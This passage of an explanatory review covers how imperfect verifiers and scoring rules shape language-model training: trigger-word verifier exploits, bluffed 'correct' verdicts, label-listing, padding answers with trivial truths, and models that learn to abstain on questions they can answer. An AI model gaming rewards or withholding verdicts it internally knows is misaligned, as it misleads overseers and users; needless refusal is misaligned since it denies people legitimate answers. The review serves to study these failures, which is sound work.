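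A systematic error can do more damage even at a lower initial rate, because it rewards the same type of wrong answer every time. In experiments covered by the review, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Another trigger worked only half the time, and the model did not exploit it.

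Helff and colleagues (2026) found an error of this type in a verifier that makes no mistakes about what it checks. In their tasks, a model must find a rule that explains how a set of examples is labelled, but the verifier checks only whether the model's answer gives the right labels. Suppose the trains in a puzzle go east if they have a red carriage. The answer "trains with a red carriage go east" states the rule, but the verifier also accepts a list of the individual trains that go east, because it gives the same labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained with verifiable rewards listed labels in this way, one of them on up to 74% of hard tasks. During training, the verifier's score began to diverge from the true score after about 250 steps. The gap stayed near zero with a stricter verifier that also tested the answer on an equivalent version of the puzzle, where a list of the original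 trains does not help.

Other systematic errors don't reward any behaviour that a model can learn to repeat. When researchers trained a model on a set of Python exercises with incomplete tests, the faults raised its training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The number of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps. These patterns come from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

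### Choosing which errors to repair

A developer who finds errors in a verifier may have time to repair only some of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that repairing the same number of errors can have very different effects. They trained a model of about 100,000 parameters on 64 one-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, their verifier accepted the right product and two specific wrong answers. One wrong answer was the same string for every problem, and the other varied from problem to problem.

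One repair removed the shared wrong answer everywhere, and the other removed all the varying ones. Both eliminated the same number of accepted errors, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equal. At the learning rate (the size of each update) chosen by the researchers' selection rule, true accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At three times that rate, the gap was 38 percentage points. The verifier's average score was at least 0.973 in every case, so the reward curve would not have shown the problem.

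The difference arises because one set of parameters produces the answers to all the problems. If the verifier accepts "07" for every problem, each update that makes "07" more likely on one problem also tends to make it more likely on the others. When only one problem accepts "07", updates from the other 63 make it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this could explain why incomplete tests that differ from task to task often do little harm, while a trick that works on every task, such as editing the test file, can come to dominate during training.

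### When bluffing pays

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so rewards based on tests can teach a model to give false verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A checker ran the function on that input and gave a reward r if it failed, and nothing otherwise. The model could also answer "correct". Because no test can confirm that answer, it earned the same reward b for every program.

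When a program is buggy, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns a reward of b. Answering "buggy" with a counterexample is an honest attempt. If such attempts succeed with probability p and earn r when they do, their average reward is pr.

Now take a GRPO group of n answers about one buggy program, in which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The group's expected mean reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting this from the expected reward for each type of answer gives its expected advantage:

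- a bluff gets (n − k)/n × (b − pr);
- an attempt gets k/n × (pr − b).

The mix of answers affects the size of the push but not its direction. Training favours attempts whenever pr is greater than b, which is the condition

p·r/b > 1

This calculation leaves out the correct programs in the training set. Answering "correct" on those programs earns b, while answering "buggy" earns nothing because no valid counterexample exists. Training on them therefore makes the model more likely to answer "correct", even on buggy programs, because it uses the same parameters for both.

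To account for this, let h be the probability that the model answers "buggy" for a given program. The average push from that program's group is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in expected reward between "buggy" and "correct". The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same verdict. Let D be the total of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and C the total over the correct ones. Let s measure how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy programs, relative to an update on other buggy programs. Training makes the model more honest when

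D(p̃r − b) − sCb > 0

where p̃ is the success rate of attempts, averaged so that programs on which the model is still undecided count most. Dividing by Db gives

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = sC/D

The correction term κ (kappa) is the pull of the correct programs. It shrinks during training because the model soon classifies nearly all of them as correct, and C falls towards zero. The derivation assumes small updates and uses an average value of s for all pairs of programs, so it predicts the direction of a step but not its size.

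### A worked case

Before reinforcement learning, one of the models, a coding model with three billion parameters, called 66% of buggy programs buggy, and its counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time (p = 0.735). In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for a bluff at b = 0.3 and the reward for a working counterexample at r = 0.51. The average reward for attempting a counterexample was therefore 0.735 × 0.51 = 0.375, which is 1.25 times the reward for a bluff (p·r/b = 1.25). In a group of eight answers with five attempts and three bluffs, the expected mean reward is 0.347. An attempt has an expected advantage of +0.028 and a bluff −0.047, so the rewards on buggy programs alone favour honesty.

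Including the correct programs changes the prediction. The researchers measured C/D as 1.04 and s as 0.89, which makes κ about 0.92. The weighted success rate p̃ was 0.67, so the left side of the condition is 0.67 × 0.51/0.3, or about 1.14, below the required 1.92. Honesty should therefore fall at first and recover once κ shrinks.

The share of buggy programs that the model labelled buggy fell to 26% after 10 steps and to zero by step 30. It stayed near zero until step 60, then reached 39% by step 100, when training ended. In a separate run without any correct programs, κ was zero and the share did not fall; it was already 92% at step 10. But by step 30 that model was also labelling every correct program buggy.

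### Rewards that are too low or too high

The table shows the results for this model and for Phi-3.5-mini, another small model. The ratio is p·r/b, with p measured before reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 100 steps, except the Phi-3.5-mini run at a ratio of 1.25, which lasted 200.

| Ratio | Coding model: buggy programs called buggy | Coding model: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
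|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Below a ratio of 1, both models learned to call almost everything correct. At 3 they caught most bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. The second failure comes from the same link between the two types of program. When the reward for a successful attempt is very high, learning to answer "buggy" also affects how the models judge correct programs, and this effect outweighs what they learn from the correct programs themselves. Measurements on the starting models predicted that this should happen above a ratio of about 2.2, and it did at 3 but not at 2. A developer who looked only at the share of bugs caught would have picked the ratio that gave the worst results on correct programs.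 Each of these results comes from a single run.

### The race and the lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. In each puzzle, a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. It can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A checker can confirm both, but the researchers gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer would correspond to "correct" in the code task.

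A model whose attempts succeeded 77% of the time at the start ended up calling every underivable puzzle derivable when the ratio was 0.80. At ratios of 1.07 and above, it was still at least 94% honest at the end of training. At 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

Recovery was possible because the checker rewarded only attempts that worked, so the model's attempts improved. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio to 1.07. The researchers call this a race because the attempts must improve before bluffs replace them.

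To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for an "underivable" answer at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The expected reward was the same at first, but under the lottery, improving did not raise the model's chance of a reward. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty collapsed in every lottery run but survived in five of the checker runs, with two more checker runs having no clear outcome. This is good evidence that the check itself matters, not just the average reward.

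Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. One of these tasks rewarded "I don't know" instead of an unconfirmed verdict, and the same threshold applied. The authors recommend training first with a high ratio under the checker, and lowering it only when the model's success rate has improved enough to keep the new ratio above 1. On harder puzzles, a model already trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, while the original model ended 20% to 47% honest with the same reward. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and nobody has tested whether the threshold holds for much larger ones or for open-ended tasks.

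"Honesty" in these experiments means the share of buggy programs or underivable puzzles for which the model gives the right verdict. A wrong verdict could come from confusion rather than bluffing. To distinguish the two, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a puzzle is derivable. They fitted it before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten Datalog models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

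The probe was less reliable on single puzzles. With its original cutoff, it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, because training had shifted their scores in that direction. A developer would therefore need some puzzles with known answers to reset the cutoff. But the models still distinguished the two types of puzzle internally, even though they had stopped reporting the difference.

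## Short factual questions and the option to say "I don't know"

No program can calculate who was president of the United States in 1995. To grade an answer to a question like this, a developer needs an answer key. The easiest way to get a reliable key is to ask only questions with one short answer that nobody disputes. Because a model can also decline to answer, graders sort replies into three groups:

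- correct, if the reply gives the answer in the key;
- incorrect, if it gives a different answer;
- not attempted, if it gives none, as in "I don't know".

The question needs to include the year because the answer to "Who is the US president?" changes over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a collection of factuality tests, therefore uses only facts that never change or that the question ties to a date. Its questions about remembered facts have answers that Wikipedia supports, so those answers were probably in a model's training data. The grader is usually another language model, which can recognise that "Bill Clinton" and "President Clinton" are the same answer.

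### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. Such misconceptions, like the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, appear often in human writing, so a model that imitates this writing may repeat them. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. One explanation in the paper is that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its errors.

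The models wrote their own answers, which people graded. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-3 to predict the human verdicts, and it was right 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training. But many developers adopted an easier-to-score multiple-choice version, which offers one true answer and four or five false ones.

That version had a serious flaw. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests on the answer options, could pick the true answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Random guessing would succeed at most 20% of the time.

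Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explained part of the problem in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Several false options were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. They released a new version to fix this. A later audit, *Judging by the Cover*, found that 25% of true answers but only 6% of false ones open with a negation such as "No", which gives models another clue. In a set with equal numbers of true and false answers, an answer that opens this way would be true about 81% of the time. A model trained on these questions could earn rewards by learning to prefer "No", which is the kind of systematic error that does the most damage.

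### SimpleQA

In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about subjects from geography to television. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and test of model errors, each question must be hard for leading models, have been answerable by 2023, and have a single answer that evidence supports and that does not change over time. One question is in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

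OpenAI's paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), describes limiting its test to short answers as a trade-off. Long answers can contain dozens of claims and are hard to grade, but a short-answer test doesn't show whether a model that improves on it also becomes more accurate in long answers. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% when the test was released.

Even questions chosen for their clear answers can have wrong reference answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found such errors in the original SimpleQA set, replaced it with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions, and improved the grader's instructions.

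### Why models guess

When asked what "PGGB" stands for, three popular chatbots each invented a different answer: a statistical term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to ask why models make things up (or "hallucinate") when they could admit ignorance. They attribute this partly to how models first learn and partly to how developers score them.

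Models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge body of text (pretraining). This leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so a model can learn the date only if the training text included it.

Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. By a well-known statistical result, about a fifth of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday never appeared in the training text. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. A pretrained model imitates its training text, so it states a date for these missing people about as often as the text would, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. About 20% of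 its birthday statements will therefore be false.

The formal result is a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that answer a question found only once in the data, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates most likely and their total probability in the training text. With s = 0.2, a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is about 18.9%.

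The calibration term matters because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. But if its training text usually gives dates, such a model is badly calibrated, and pretraining pushes models towards calibration. The theorem therefore explains why pretrained models make these errors, but does not imply that finished chatbots must make them. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is nearly tight by describing a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, guesses the rest and errs at almost exactly this rate. Other errors have different causes. For example, models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications are probably mentioned more than once.

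Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual scores discourage it. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and count "I don't know" as a failure. Because only an answer can earn a point, guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under its instructions, a grader could still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and an answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

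On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini almost never abstained, and answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made 3.7 times as many errors.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The classic remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to earn

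p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

The engineer C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970. The table applies it to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
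| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Developers can get the same behaviour without a penalty by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can hold. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes the penalty for errors. When they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% with the same instruction. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate than o4-mini in the ordinary test because of its caution rather than because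 it had less knowledge.

### The four-model experiment

The researchers then tested whether scoring rules affect the case for adopting a method that reduces errors. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models. With the method, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

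| Model | No rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model. A developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would have left it out, even though it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%.

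With an open rubric, the check improved every score. The gains in the middle column are less informative because abstaining could not raise the score there, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The check also helps when models don't know about the penalty. With a penalty of 1 applied to answers given without a rubric, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty, without the check, raised it from 0.05 to 0.18.

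Telling models about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response to stated penalties when they tested eleven leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the instructions set a penalty of 100. At that penalty, getting 90% right and 10% wrong gives an average score of −9.1.

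People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model that abstains appropriately when an open rubric states the penalty for a wrong answer may still abstain too often or too rarely for ordinary users.

### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, applies a fixed penalty of 1. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The benchmark reports three numbers:

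- accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly;
- the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and ranges from −100 to 100;
- the hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all replies that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

When Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In early December, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions, but models do about equally well on the private ones,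 so memorising published questions probably explains little of these scores.

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and net score. If it answered 79% of questions correctly and its net score was 67, then it answered 79 − 67 = 12% incorrectly, and the remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions it did not get right, which was 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%.

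A model can do well on any one of these numbers without being reliable, since guessing at every question maximises accuracy and refusing every question gives a hallucination rate of 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier set of questions, at 1%. This model has only about one billion parameters, too few to store many specialised facts, so it probably achieved that rate by declining to answer almost every question.

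The net score is harder to exploit, because refusing everything scores 0 and random guessing usually scores less. But models with the same net score can have very different hallucination rates. A model with 67% correct answers and no incorrect ones would match Claude Fable 5.2's net score, with a hallucination rate of 0% instead of 57%. If each error subtracted 3 points, the more cautious model would still score 67 and Claude Fable 5.2 would drop to 43. Users for whom errors are more harmful, such as hospitals, could reasonably prefer the more cautious model.

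### Abstention as a training reward

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards using GRPO. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for abstaining. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both earn −1 under the binary reward, so the group produces no update. Under the ternary reward, the group's mean is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. *TruthRL*'s version of GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

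Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty for errors, which they call reinforced hesitation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, the penalty for an error is L and the reward for abstaining is *a*, then a model with probability p of being correct should answer when p − L(1 − p) > *a*, that is, when p exceeds (L + *a*)/(1 + L).

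| Training reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, binary | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL, abstention penalised | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| TruthRL, ternary | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| TruthRL, abstention rewarded | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| Reinforced hesitation | +1 | 0 | −L | L/(1 + L) |
| Intellectual humility | +1 | a | −1 | (1 + a)/2 |

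Wei and colleagues tested these rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that could read retrieved documents. The ternary reward reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%. Their net score, called truthfulness, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. With the binary reward, the model answered more questions correctly (60.3%), but it got 39.5% wrong and almost stopped abstaining.

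In the other variants, the model abstained more often as the score for abstaining rose, which is consistent with the thresholds. It abstained on 15.4% of questions when abstaining lost half a point, 24.0% when it earned nothing and 33.7% when it earned half a point. The neutral version had the best net score, as expected, because the net score also gives 0 for abstaining.

To test reinforced hesitation on competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Correct answers fell from 88.6% to about 63%, so the model lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided. The average score rises from −0.25 to 0.35 if each error deducts 10 points, but falls from 0.77 to 0.60 if each deducts 1 point.

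Passing unanswered questions to other models can recover some of the lost answers. When the model trained with the highest penalty abstained, the researchers gave the question to one trained with a lower penalty, and so on down to a model trained with no penalty. This raised accuracy to 90.0%, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. But the last model still guesses, so the method also allows more errors.

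### Learning to refuse everything

A model rewarded for abstaining may abstain too much. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it has repeatedly failed. On school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time, although the original model could solve 83.0% of them. The model trained with their own method abstained on 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

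In the abstention task of Bottman and Oblomkov, a small model received a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". Initially, 70.1% of its answers to school mathematics problems were correct, so answering gave a higher average reward than abstaining only if the reward for a correct answer was more than 1.43 (1/0.701) times the reward for abstaining. In runs well below that ratio, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of new problems.

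Penalties for errors can have the same effect. In logic-puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, a penalty of 20 led a model to abstain on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% after about 80 training steps, then fell to 10% by step 300.

A model that followed Chow's rule would keep answering the easy questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* why training may not produce that behaviour. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and that a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses 4.5. Answering earns 0.45 points on average for an easy question and −3.4 for a hard one, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But if it answers everything, it averages −1.475, and the larger losses on hard questions push it towards abstaining.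 Because it uses the same parameters for both types of question, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones.

To see why the model can get stuck, let P be its probability of answering a given question. The update to its tendency to answer is proportional to

P(1 − P) × (expected score for answering + pull of the starting model)

The second term in the brackets comes from the penalty developers add to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. But the factor P(1 − P) multiplies both terms, and it is about 250 times smaller when P is 0.001 than when P is 0.5. At that point, neither the points available on easy questions nor the drift penalty has much effect. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from −1.475 to almost 0, which looks like progress.

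Che and colleagues confirmed this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. On 500 questions the model was good at, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A seven-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

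When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can also change the penalty a developer intended for wrong answers. If only one of eight attempts gives an answer and the other seven abstain, a correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 so that it would answer only when more than 90% sure.

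These results help explain why TruthRL avoided the problem. Its penalty was 1, which this division leaves unchanged. With retrieved documents, its starting model also had a positive net score, so answering did not lose points on average. Without the documents, the Llama model started at −4.4 but still answered more than half of the questions after training. A negative starting score therefore suggests a risk of collapse but doesn't guarantee it. Che and colleagues chose training questions that met their conditions for collapse, so their experiments don't show how often it would happen with ordinary data.

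To fix this, they propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. After training, developers set a confidence threshold, and the system withholds answers below it. The training reward combines a point for a correct answer with a score for accurate confidence. Correctness has to carry more weight, because otherwise a model could gain by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly and reporting no confidence in those answers. In the test with the smaller model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

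The evidence does not yet favour one approach in every setting. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that whenever errors carried a penalty, directly rewarding abstention gave better scores than training a model to state its confidence. Their starting model already answered most questions correctly, whereas Che and colleagues used a mix of questions on which answering everything lost points.

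## Long answers checked claim by claim

A single verdict is enough for a short factual answer, but for a biography or an explanation it would treat one wrong date like a page of inventions. Graders for long answers therefore usually work in five steps:

1. split the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact;
2. decide which claims are checkable;
3. retrieve evidence for each claim, for example from Wikipedia or a web search;
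4. judge whether the evidence supports the claim;
5. combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1869, won two Nobel Prizes and inspired millions. The first step splits this into four claims. A grader that drops "inspired millions" as uncheckable will find support for only two of the other three, because Curie was born in 1867.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

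Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, applied this approach to biographies. They checked atomic facts instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. FActScore is the share of an answer's atomic facts that a chosen source supports (Wikipedia in their tests). The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies but would fail for a question like whether remote work lowers productivity.

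Human checkers gave ChatGPT a score of 58% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Because each biography cost about $4 to check, the researchers also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each fact against retrieved passages. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human averages. Close averages are less reassuring for training models than for ranking them, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but a model in training can learn which false claims pass. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes came from accepting false claims.

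Automation also removed a safeguard. Human checkers could mark a fact as irrelevant, which counted against the answer, but the automatic version checks only whether each fact is supported.

In 2024, SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond biographies by searching Google, rewriting vague claims so that they make sense alone, and removing claims that a model considers irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracts claims that cannot or need not be checked, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number", and that its relevance check discards some checkable ones. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about specific events or states, and uses the surrounding sentences to resolve words like "he". Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

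| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Everything in the text | Everything, with vague references rewritten | Only verifiable events and states |
| Relevance | Human version only | A model removes irrelevant claims | No check |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Score | Precision | F1 at K | F1 at K |

A claim can lack support and still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of them and contradicted under 3%. The rest were inconclusive. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one "unsupported" category, so a reward based on it also discourages true claims that are hard to look up. One example is the claim that a championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Search results can confirm the win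 and the reputation without establishing the link between them.

### Precision, recall and F1 at K

If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is

P = S/T

A model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact. Recall is meant to prevent this, but nobody has a list of everything a good answer should contain. SAFE and VeriScore instead set a target number of supported claims, K, and define

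recall at K = min(S/K, 1)

F1 at K = 2PR/(P + R), where R is recall at K

The F1 score is 0 if S is 0. If K is 20, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has the same precision, but its recall and F1 are both 0.8.

The choice of K can change a score a great deal. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 in SAFE's original tests when K was 64 and 66.4 when K was 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in all the compared models' answers, so a model's score depends partly on the other models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore but sets K to the median number of supported claims. This usually makes K lower, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

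### From score to reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a reward for GRPO. One motive was that two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had precision 10 and 13 points lower in long answers than similar models without that training. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code had neglected factuality. They cut the time needed to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, and used this reward, in a method later called FactGRPO:

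reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1.

The table shows how different weights affected an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with results averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a stronger model, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

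| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second trained version has the highest precision and more supported claims than the original model, but the lowest win rate. It learned to add true general statements that were barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and listing many correct facts about immigration law.

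The arithmetic of the first term shows why a model might pad its answers with trivial claims. Suppose the model can either replace the answer that has 8 supported claims out of 10 with a longer one of equal quality, or add ten trivial true claims to it.

| Answer | Precision | F1 at 20 | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 16 of 20 claims supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
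| The first answer plus ten trivial truths | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The padding adds 0.13 to the reward, more than the 0.1 that the answer could lose by failing the preference comparison. Longer answers gain less from padding. The main trained model averaged about 29 supported claims out of 40, and adding ten trivial truths to such an answer would raise its reward by only 0.06, less than that possible loss. This may partly explain why a weight of 0.1 was enough to restore the win rate. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, and they acknowledge that a model trained against VeriScore may learn its quirks.

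### Repetition and copying

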